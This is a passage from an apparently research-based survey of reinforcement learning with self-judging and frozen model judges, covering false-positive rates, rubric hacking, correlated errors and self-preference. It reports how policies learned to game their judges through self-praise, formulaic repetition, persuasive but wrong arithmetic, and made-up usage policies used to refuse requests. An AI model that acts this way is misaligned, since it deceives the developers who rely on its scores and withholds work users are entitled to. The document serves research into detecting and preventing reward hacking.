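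| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.3 | 41.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 54.3 | 56.2 | 59.7 |

Scores from a second grader, from another developer, Mistral, also improved in every case. These are among the largest gains with a frozen judge on open-ended tasks, but the judge had a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, though not a model answer. Both training and testing used rubrics, so the policy may have learned to cover more of the expected points without learning any more medicine or science. After training on science rubrics, it scored 26.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, where guessing would score 25%.

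*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses no rubrics, but its judge is the current policy, not a frozen copy. The policy, Qwen3-8B, writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair several times, with the order reversed in half of the comparisons. An answer's reward depends on how often it wins. The policy also gets a reward for judging consistently, meaning that its verdicts agree with the overall ranking.

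On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, the model's length-corrected win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. GPT-4o preferred its summaries and stories to those of the untrained model about 62% of the time. The design of the reward seems to have mattered. Without the reward for consistent judging, the AlpacaEval score reached only 54.5%. Without a rule that limits the advantage of long answers, the average summary grew to more than 1,000 tokens, compared with about 600 with it.

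Ou and colleagues also trained a policy to match the wording of human-written summaries, a kind of ground truth, as closely as possible. GPT-4o chose the self-judged policy's summaries over this policy's 99% of the time. For open-ended tasks, a poor reference can therefore be a worse guide than the model's own judgement. But GPT-4o and the training judge may both favour summaries that people would not, and the study's main comparisons had no human raters.

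Self-judging can also supplement ground truth. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer questions about a text, rewarding it for matching the correct answer. In a second run, they added a reward from the live policy for answers that the text supports, even if those answers seem false. On texts that contradict common knowledge, the extra reward raised the share of answers faithful to the text from 61.8% to 70.4%.

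The improvement came with lower average accuracy on ordinary reading questions, which fell from 62.1% to 57%. On DROP, a dataset that requires calculation as well as reading, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

Agents that act over many steps are harder to judge than written answers. In *S3Gym* (2026), models scored their own actions in game-like environments, and these scores influenced what they later learned from. The scores agreed only partly with the environments' true rewards, and were less reliable where success depended on hidden information or an opponent's strategy. Scoring individual steps accurately was not enough for the agents to improve, because they still had to turn the feedback into general rules for what to do next.

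### Frozen copies compared with other judges

In several experiments, replacing the frozen copy with a stronger judge helped surprisingly little. *Grad2Reward* trained the same policy, Qwen2.5 1.5B, with four judges. The policy's average score over the four test sets was 44.6 with its frozen copy as the judge and 45.3 with Qwen3-30B, which has about twenty times as many parameters. Two judges of intermediate size gave 45.2 and 44.7. The rubrics are a likely reason, because checking whether an answer mentions a particular fact takes far less knowledge than judging the answer as a whole.

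Lee and colleagues got similar results without rubrics. On pairs of summaries, labels from PaLM 2 L, a large model, matched human preferences 78% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the smaller PaLM 2 XS. The policies trained on those labels differed much less. Raters preferred the policy trained with the large labeller to the initial model 71% of the time, and the one trained with the small labeller 68% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

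The small labeller in this experiment was not an exact copy of the policy, which had received extra training on summaries. The experiment still suggests that a judge can be wrong about more than a third of the comparisons and be useful, provided its errors don't consistently favour bad answers.

Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, using as judge either a frozen copy of itself or one of five other frozen models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral-Nemo. They also trained other models with the frozen Qwen3-4B-Base as judge. The choice of model to train affected accuracy much more than the choice of judge, although accuracy eventually declined under two of the external judges.

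Even weak judges did well, which Rentschler and Roberts see as support for the view that checking is easier than solving. The result could be explained equally well by training mainly bringing out abilities that the policy already has. In that case, those abilities would determine the outcome, and any judge that is right somewhat more often than not would be good enough. Repeating the comparison on problems that the policy can rarely solve would help to distinguish the two explanations.

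Simonds and colleagues used GPT-4o as an external judge to train a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had already learned from the answers of a DeepSeek reasoning model. This version's score on the Integration Bee exam rose from 50% to 67%, and it was still improving when the researchers stopped because of the cost. The ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B, trained with a frozen copy of itself as judge, had gained 8 points and then stopped improving.

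GPT-4o may well be the better judge, as it was less sensitive to prompt wording and harder to exploit. But the two experiments also used different policies, and a policy trained on a reasoning model's answers may have had more latent ability for reinforcement learning to bring out. Only training the same policy with each judge could show how much of the 17-point gain was due to GPT-4o.

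## How the model learns to win approval without being right

Freezing a judge fixes its standard but not its false-positive rate, because training changes which wrong answers reach it.

In the Countdown group, the judge accepts one of the five wrong answers. If the model reached the policy that training with a KL penalty aims for, the judge would accept 65% of its wrong answers at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1, where the model almost never gives the wrong answers that the judge rejects. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* measured this kind of rise with the initial model as a frozen judge. After one round of self-judged training, the judge accepted 89% of a four-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, up from 65%.

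In the Countdown example, accuracy doubles from 38% to 75% as the false-positive rate rises, so a higher false-positive rate isn't necessarily a failure. Accuracy falls only if the judge rewards some wrong answers more than correct ones. In the earlier example, the policy is right 30% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the initial model also writes another kind of wrong answer once in a thousand times, and the judge accepts it 99% of the time, that answer is too rare to show up in a test of the judge's accuracy. But at β = 0.01, its advantage of 0.09 in average reward over correct answers multiplies its odds against them by exp(9), or about 8,100, and the target policy writes it 96% of the time. This is *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises without a rise in what it was meant to measure.

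Training may not reach that target, but such answers are easier to learn than correct ones because a way of writing that wins the judge's approval on one question will often win it on the next. The policy can therefore learn it from the whole training set, whereas correct solutions differ from question to question.

The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes systems in which one model kept rewriting a prompt to raise the score from a model judge. Although no weights changed, the search still converged on the judge's errors instead of averaging them out.

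### Four prompts for one puzzle

The clearest case with a frozen copy is the Countdown experiment by Simonds and colleagues. At the start of training, their judge was good at rejecting wrong answers under all four judging prompts. Under three of the prompts, the policy then learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the judge's reward diverged from the true reward, which the checking program computed separately. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, the two rewards did not diverge.

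All four prompts looked usable on the initial policy's answers, so a test on those answers could not have singled out the fourth. Their differences appeared only when a policy trained against them.

Letting the judge read only the text between the answer tags didn't prevent the exploitation, because the policy could still write anything inside them. Deceptive formatting and misleading calculations fooled small judges in these experiments. For Countdown, a program could also delete everything except numbers and arithmetic signs. But that program would already be nearly a checker, and for a task without a checker the judge usually has to read prose.

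Explicit criteria worked much better, but the conditions were favourable. A Countdown solution only needs to be checked for the right numbers, permitted operations and the right total, whereas an essay or a medical answer can't be judged by such a short list. Without the checking program, Simonds and colleagues would have seen only reward rising under all four prompts. The fourth prompt kept working throughout their training, but it might not have done so in a longer run.

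The prompt's wording mattered less with GPT-4o as the judge, so an explicit prompt may partly make up for a weak judge by specifying checks that a stronger one would make anyway.

### A long run against a live judge

Rentschler and Roberts repeated their live-judge run on school mathematics and kept training long after accuracy had levelled off above 90%. The reward continued to rise, and then accuracy dropped sharply.

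The written solutions had become formulaic and increasingly unrelated to the problem. Many repeated the final answer over and over, or assured the reader that it was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever a question suggests. Their judge was vulnerable to this because it read the whole solution, and the reward was the probability it gave to answering "Yes".

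Since the judge in this run was live, there are two possible explanations. The policy may have found answers that the initial model would also have approved, or training may have made the judge more likely to approve answers. Rentschler and Roberts don't report an equally long run with the frozen copy. In their shorter comparison, however, accuracy also peaked and then declined under two frozen external judges, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, so this can happen even when the judge doesn't change. It can also happen without a judging step, since Shafayat and colleagues found that a majority-vote reward can come to track the policy's confidence instead of its correctness.

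**Adding three frozen external judges** to the live one smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still collapsed. This negative result is stronger because averaging log-probabilities heavily penalizes answers that divide the judges. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.95 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the result is the same as from a single judge at 0.30, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.72. The policy must therefore have found solutions that most of the judges endorsed and none firmly rejected. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* also finds that plausible errors transfer between judges, and gets better results by making a judge commit to its own answer first.

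The remedy that worked was to put the correct answer into the judge's prompt for a small share of the training questions. Accuracy remained stable throughout the long training run when 10% of the questions included the answer, and slipped only slightly when 1% did. GSM8K, the training set, has about 7,500 questions, so 1% is about 75 known answers.

The known answers probably work by removing the reward for formulaic solutions. Suppose a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99. The policy then gains 0.095 in log-probability on each ordinary question. If the probability falls to 1 in 10,000 whenever the judge can see that the answer is wrong, the policy loses 9.1 on each of those questions. If they make up 1% of all questions, the average loss is 0.091, which cancels almost all of the gain. Rentschler and Roberts explain instead that the known answers anchor the judge's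 notion of correctness. That can't be quite right, because nothing trains the judge on those answers and its reply enters the update only as a number.

The result may therefore depend on the log-probability reward, which has no lower limit. With yes/no verdicts, the policy can lose at most 1 on a question. In the same example, the average loss at 1% would be about 0.009, a tenth of the gain. Cancelling the advantage would take true answers on about 9% of the questions. Nobody seems to have tested this remedy on a judge like the one Simonds and colleagues used.

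**Stopping early.** Rentschler and Roberts point out that one can also stop training when accuracy on a validation set starts to fall, although this doesn't fix the judge's weakness. This also requires true answers, because the reward rises both before and during the collapse. A developer with 75 true answers could use them on the judge, which lets training continue, or as a validation set, which would detect a sharp collapse but could easily miss a decline of a few points.

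### Which flaw the policy finds first

Most judges have many flaws, and a policy exploits only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems against seven external judges. The judges saw the correct answer but still accepted some replies that contained no mathematics.

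Multiplying how often the initial policy produces a flaw by how often the judge accepts it predicts which flaw the model will exploit first. With 256 answers in each training step, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A flaw that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about once. The model should learn the first flaw sooner, even though the judge accepts the second more often. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it exploited the flaw with the highest product first. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

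A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model would learn to exploit it. Of two related judges, the model exploited the one with 98% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93% accuracy in one of three.

The exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the initial policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's comparison of answers within a group. When most answers in a group fail, an accepted exploit scores well above the group's average. Exploits on hard problems received about 2.6 times the advantage they would have had on easy ones. The earlier example, in which the judge accepted one of eight wrong answers, is the extreme case. Unfortunately, developers are also most likely to lack an answer key for hard problems.

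These flaws hardly ever appear in the policy's natural answers, so Lyu and colleagues first trained the policy to produce them more often. Without that training, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. This result is reassuring for short runs with a similar policy, but the study tracked only a list of known flaws, and a larger policy trained for longer may find others.

Their experiment also suggests that fixing a judge's flaws one at a time, as one does by making its prompt more explicit after each failure, may not stop the policy from exploiting the judge. In two repeat runs, they blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited. The policy exploited another one instead, 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

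### Holding the policy near its starting point

Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Rentschler and Roberts used a KL penalty, which might have prevented these failures. The penalty discourages behaviour that is rare in the initial model. If the initial model writes a certain kind of answer once in a thousand times, switching to it completely incurs a penalty of β · ln(1000), or 6.9β. In the example at the start of this section, β = 0.01 makes the penalty 0.07, which is too low to stop the exploit. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69, which keeps the exploit below 1% of the target policy's answers, and 99% are correct.

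The penalty can easily fix that example because the initial model is already right 30% of the time. On a harder question, where correct answers are as rare as the exploit, at one in a thousand, the penalty discourages both equally. At β = 0.1, the target policy then gives the exploit 56% of the time and a correct answer 23% of the time. A KL penalty doesn't distinguish rare good answers from rare bad ones, so it protects least on the hard questions where Lyu and colleagues found all the exploitation.

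Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies on general instructions against external judges and checked the results with a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. They tried KL penalties with β from 0.001 to 0.1, and none improved the policy in gpt-oss-120b's assessment. A larger β might have reduced exploitation further, but it would also have held back real improvement.

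Better judging appeared to help more. Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of judge to imitate gpt-oss-120b, one that wrote out its reasoning before scoring and one that gave a score at once. Both agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well on a fixed set of answers. But when the judges without reasoning supplied the reward, the training reward rose while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell. Models trained with the reasoning judges came to receive very high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

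When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. These answers also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge on a creative-writing benchmark where a policy with eight billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The scoring prompt already contained a rule against answers designed to win high scores, which Liu and colleagues had added after seeing such answers in preliminary runs. Unlike on Countdown, explicit instructions were not enough to prevent the problem.

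### Rubrics as targets

A rubric lists specific criteria, which leaves the judge less to decide. This helped the frozen copies in *Grad2Reward*. Several studies from 2026 examine what happens when a policy trains on a rubric, but all of them use external judges.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a flaw in the reward to observe how the policy learned to exploit it. One judge scored Qwen3-4B's answers against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained self-praise. The researchers trained one policy on instruction following and another on health questions, and tested each on a benchmark for its subject.

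| Policy | Instruction following (IFBench) | Health questions (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without the bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The reward kept rising as the policies learned to praise their own answers, but both policies ended up worse than the untrained model. A benchmark that uses a model as judge could fail to show this decline. On Arena-Hard, one such general benchmark, the self-praising policy trained on instructions scored 10.5, while the one trained without the bonus scored 8.5.

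Self-praise took hold after about 478 steps on instructions and 460 on health questions, so a trial run of 400 steps would not have revealed the flaw in the judge. A bonus for phrases of blessing took effect after only 68 steps on health questions but never did on instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy learns to exploit a flaw sooner when the rewarded feature already tends to accompany good answers, because ordinary progress then makes the feature more common. No hacking appeared in two of their eight settings.

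A planted bonus shows how a policy responds to a flaw of known size, but gives little evidence of how bad the flaws of real judges are. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges without planting a flaw. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the policy's newly earned credits on the rubric criteria were unanimously rejected by a panel of three frontier models.

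With the weak judge, the share of bad credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or only mentioned the right topic.

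Some of the gains reported in *Grad2Reward* may reflect a lenient grader. Its main grader was a Qwen3-30B model, and in tests before training, Mahmoud and colleagues found that on 37% of all medical criteria, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave credit that the panel's majority withheld. However, scores from the second grader in *Grad2Reward* also improved.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to tell when to stop training without true answers or a stronger judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and then compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the policy already writes as if it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward continued to rise almost to the end. The measure would have been useful in the run with the weak judge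 on medical questions, where the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. However, it needs a rubric, and nobody has shown that it works for a single question like "Is the answer correct?"

Even with a strong judge and training stopped at the right time, answers can get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. The three frontier models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model when they graded without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly listed things that a good answer should contain, and the surest way to satisfy such a list is to say more. The judge could therefore apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer.

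Two other methods change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that the policy doesn't keep optimising the same list. This should make one badly worded criterion harder to exploit, but a habit like self-praise might raise the judge's scores whichever criteria remain. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. This could also fix omissions, if they are foreseen. The experiments with planted flaws suggest that foreseeing them is hard, since a policy may need hundreds of steps to expose a loophole in the rubric or its judge.

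## When the judge shares the errors of the model it judges

Some wrong answers pass from the start of training because the judge makes the same mistakes as the policy. A stock phrase or self-praise can also get a wrong answer accepted, but the policy has to discover these first.

Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and a question asks for its original price. The correct answer is £100, but a policy that adds 20% back to the sale price gets £96. A copy that checks the answer the same way also gets £96, so it accepts the wrong answer and would reject the correct one. If the policy had used the right method but made a mistake in the division, the copy would probably have caught the mistake, because it is unlikely to make the same one. A copy can therefore correct random mistakes more easily than misconceptions. To catch the misconception, it has to use a different method, such as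 taking 20% off £96, which gives £76.80 instead of £80.

The same point can be put in numbers. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability m and otherwise gives the correct answer. Its frozen copy solves the question afresh and accepts whatever matches its own result. It then accepts the wrong answer with probability m and the correct one with probability 1 − m, so

TPR − FPR = 1 − 2m

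If the model makes a mistake one time in ten, the difference is 0.8, and training should remove the mistake. The difference falls to −0.8 for a mistake the model makes nine times in ten, which training should entrench. The false-positive rate is highest on the questions where the policy most needs correction.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern between different models. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same provider or family. A frozen copy is even more similar to the policy than another model from the same family would be.

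### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* measures what happens when a model trains on such verdicts. The main runs used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model's usual reasoning mode was off, and it had to reply in a fixed format with only brief working and a final answer. These restrictions cut its accuracy to 21%, which left many errors to study.

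In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The current model, rather than a frozen copy, then judged them without seeing the correct solutions. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained on the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model. A hidden audit compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers to 1,319 test problems that were not used in training. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%.

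A judge that had become more lenient could have produced the same figures, so Zhou froze the initial model and had it judge the policy's wrong answers to 128 of the test problems. Its false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89%, and because the judge was fixed, the answers had changed. The rate rose from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before, with tidy working and faulty arithmetic.

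The frozen copy was used here only to measure the change, not to supply rewards. Since it also wrongly accepted the new answers, training directly on its verdicts would probably have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test this. The effect doesn't appear in every run. When Gemma-3-12B trained on its own verdicts, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three runs and did not rise in the other two.

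A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches to the correct answers instead of using the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. With the judge's verdicts, acceptance rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat, so the reward, not the training method, caused the inflated acceptance. But the small gain in the control also shows that this training could not teach the model much even with perfect rewards. The flat accuracy under self-judging is therefore weaker evidence against self-judging than it first appears.

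The initial verdicts carried some information. The judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, so keeping only the accepted answers would have raised accuracy from 21% to 28%. This positive generation-verification gap evidently wasn't enough to prevent the inflation. Perhaps the verdicts mostly separated easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help when training on pairs of answers to the same question.

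### How far approval can exceed accuracy

Let a be the policy's accuracy and FNR the judge's false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR of all answers. Subtracting a leaves the amount by which the judge overstates accuracy, which Zhou calls the judge–truth gap:

judge–truth gap = (1 − a) · FPR − a · FNR

Before training, the judge overstated accuracy by 51 points (0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.51). Training increased the overstatement to 74 points.

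Since FPR is at most 1 and FNR at least 0, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. This bound only restates that a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers, so no experiment could violate it, although Zhou describes it as falsifiable. A version that uses the initial model's accuracy could fail if training made the policy much less accurate. That version held in these runs, where its ceiling was 79 points.

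The bound does explain why the gap shrinks when the model reasons freely. In those runs, accuracy before training was between 76% and 88%, and the gap was about 9 to 13 points. In one run with 84% accuracy, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but only 16% of the answers were wrong, so it overstated accuracy by about 9 points. The gap was small more because the policy made few errors than because the judge caught them. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the gap was slightly negative, at −4 points, because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

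The 74-point gap therefore describes a model that was not allowed to reason, on problems it could mostly solve by reasoning. It demonstrates a mechanism but is a poor estimate of the damage in ordinary training. Problems that stay hard even when the model can reason freely give a better estimate. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, with its reasoning on, and judge them itself. For a single program, the judge overstated the pass rate by 20 points. Picking the judge's favourite of the 16 is a rough stand-in for training. This raised the overstatement to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

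### Judges from other families

If the judge and policy share errors, the obvious remedy is to use a different judge. Zhou had several external judges grade the Qwen3-4B policy's answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
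| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

In the run shown, a panel of three judges that had to be unanimous still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, only slightly less than the 57% that Llama accepted alone. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65%.

Most of this failure comes from each judge being far too lenient by itself. If the three judges had erred independently, they would still all have accepted 0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568 = 47% of the wrong answers. The correlation between their errors added eight percentage points. Better evidence of shared errors is that Gemma and Llama accepted more wrong answers after training, although neither had supplied any rewards.

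Using the panel as the reward didn't solve the problem. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and their joint false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also accepted wrong answers more often. Training on Llama's verdicts alone led to a smaller but still large overstatement of 40 points, compared with 61 when the model judged itself on the same 128 problems.

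Zhou offers a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer when the answer is more plausible. Then any voting rule in which an extra acceptance never turns a pass into a fail is also more likely to pass plausible wrong answers, and training the policy to be plausible exploits this weakness. The argument depends on all judges responding to the same signal, but Llama's much smaller rise suggests that they do so only in part.

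Studies of judging without training also find that extra judges add less than their number suggests. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), φ was 0.39, so nine judges counted for 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case in the whole test. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Kim and colleagues (2025) found substantial dependence between errors across more than 350 language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors remained correlated between two different kinds of judge, and when the researchers switched to each vendor's more expensive models.

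Looking for disagreement among judges will not expose errors they share, because an internally consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to detect (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026). External judges can still be useful, as Lu and colleagues' tests of reasoning models showed.

### Solving before judging

Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers even when told to work out the answer for itself and to reject if uncertain. Yet it could solve 93% of the problems when it was shown no answer. A judge that solved each problem independently, and accepted only answers that matched its own, could accept a wrong answer only when its own solution was wrong, which would be at most about 7% of the time on these problems. Qwen3-4B accepted wrong answers at about ten times that rate, so the answer in the prompt must have influenced its verdicts. Zhou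 calls this influence "anchoring".

The remedy is to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which stays visible throughout. This cut the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, and the judge's own answers were correct 97% of the time. Hiding the policy's answer from the judge altogether worked about equally well. When used as a training reward, this blind version accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs, but the policy's accuracy stayed essentially flat.

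The order of the steps may not explain the whole improvement. The model got 97% of the problems right as a judge, but only about 30% as the initial policy, when it could not reason. The judge's committed answer must have drawn on reasoning that the experiment denied the policy. In ordinary training the policy can reason too, so a frozen copy would not have this advantage.

When the judge and the solver do equal reasoning, the remedy reduces judging to solving the problem again. If the initial model gives an answer with probability q, its frozen copy will commit to the same answer, and accept it, with probability q. Filtering the initial policy's answers then makes each one's probability proportional to q². This is sharpening with β = 1, which lowered accuracy from 38% to 23% in the Countdown example. In the coat problem, the copy would commit to £96 and accept it. The reason for using a judge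 was that the model may recognise good answers it can't reliably produce, and the remedy leaves that ability unused.

Zhou's results on code fit this account. Committing first reduced the overstatement from 38 to 23 points when Qwen3-8B judged the programs, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method works if the judge can solve the task and its errors are largely independent of the policy's, an assumption that Zhou states. A developer with a solver that reliable could also have it write an answer key and train on that.

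The remedy also needs an answer short enough to match exactly. For open-ended work, Zhou suggests the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of software tests before reading the answer, but leaves this for future research. This approach might preserve more of the judge's advantage, since listing what a good essay needs is easier than writing one, but a judge with a misconception could still write it into the rubric.

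### Does a judge favour its own answers?

On open-ended tasks, a judge might also favour answers that resemble its own, whatever their quality. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested models for this on summaries of news articles in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), leading models could recognise their own summaries and preferred them, the preference rose with the ability to recognise them, and fine-tuning strengthened both. The preference appeared even when people judged the summaries to be equally good.

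A capable model should often prefer its own answers, though, because they are often better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested whether this preference was deserved using mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. On competition mathematics problems that only one of two models answered correctly, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But in the rarer cases where its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Having the judges reason before giving a verdict reduced this tendency.

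In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges' apparent preference for their own answers depended on authorship. On questions that a judge had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge preferred the replacement. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. When they reran the 2024 experiment on summaries, the effect reversed. With GPT-5 deciding which summaries were inferior, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries. Some self-preference remained elsewhere, such as an excess of 23 points for Llama-3.3-70B on a test of general knowledge.

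This result matters for the fairness of model comparisons, but it does little to ease concerns about self-judged training. Roytburg and colleagues subtract a judge's tendency to accept wrong answers, whoever wrote them, to questions that it gets wrong itself. That tendency is the problem in self-judged training, because a wrong answer earns the same reward whether the judge accepts it for this reason or because it prefers its own answers.

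A general bias towards its own writing would do less harm, because every answer in a GRPO group comes from the policy and a bonus added to every score cancels out. Self-preference affects training only if it favours some of the policy's answers over others. For example, a judge that gave higher scores to answers that sounded more like the initial model would make the policy less likely to adopt useful changes in style.

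Whether models recognise their own writing is also doubtful. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models texts that the same ten had written. The models named the right author about 10 or 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and attributed nearly all the texts to the GPT and Claude families. This contradicts the 2024 finding, although picking one author out of ten is harder than the earlier tests.

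Later studies disagree about the role of recognition. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own outputs more when they recognised them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic cues to authorship and found no significant self-preference after controlling for differences in quality and strictness. However, labels naming the author did bias the judges.

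*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) suggests that a judge can favour its own answers without recognising them. In a test on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. The judges favoured answers from their own model family by about as much, and revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect. Shared beliefs about medicine could explain this, because a judge will naturally approve of advice it would have given, even if it is unsound.

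### Flaws in the initial model's values

Values can fail in the same way as facts, but there is no answer key to show it. Suppose the initial model flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and the frozen judge's scores for flattering answers differ from its other scores by a constant δ. The target policy of training with a KL penalty then multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(δ/β). With β = 0.05, the possible outcomes are:

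| Judge's attitude to flattery | Share of flattering answers in the target policy |
|---|---|
| Indifferent (δ = 0) | 20% |
| Slightly in favour (δ = +0.05) | 40% |
| Slightly against (δ = −0.05) | 8% |

A frozen copy can therefore preserve, amplify or correct a flaw, depending on how it scores the model's behaviour. The survey *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) argues that an AI judge with flawed principles will instil them consistently and efficiently. The survey does not measure this effect, and its argument applies only when the scores favour the flaw.

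Correction requires the copy to give its own bad behaviour low scores, which is possible in principle. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become harmful after narrow fine-tuning on bad trivia answers or bad code. When asked, these models rated themselves as much more harmful than the original models did. A damaged copy may still be able to identify its own flaws. But the study didn't use these ratings as a reward, and a judge could correctly describe an answer as harsh and still score it highly. The judge's question probably matters a great deal, since asking "Is this answer harsh?" could expose a flaw that would be rewarded if the question were "Is this a good answer?"

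Self-judging is likely to preserve the judge's own leanings wherever they go unnoticed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preferences, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma. When they scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama-based model ranked versions of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma-based model ranked versions of "Love" highest.

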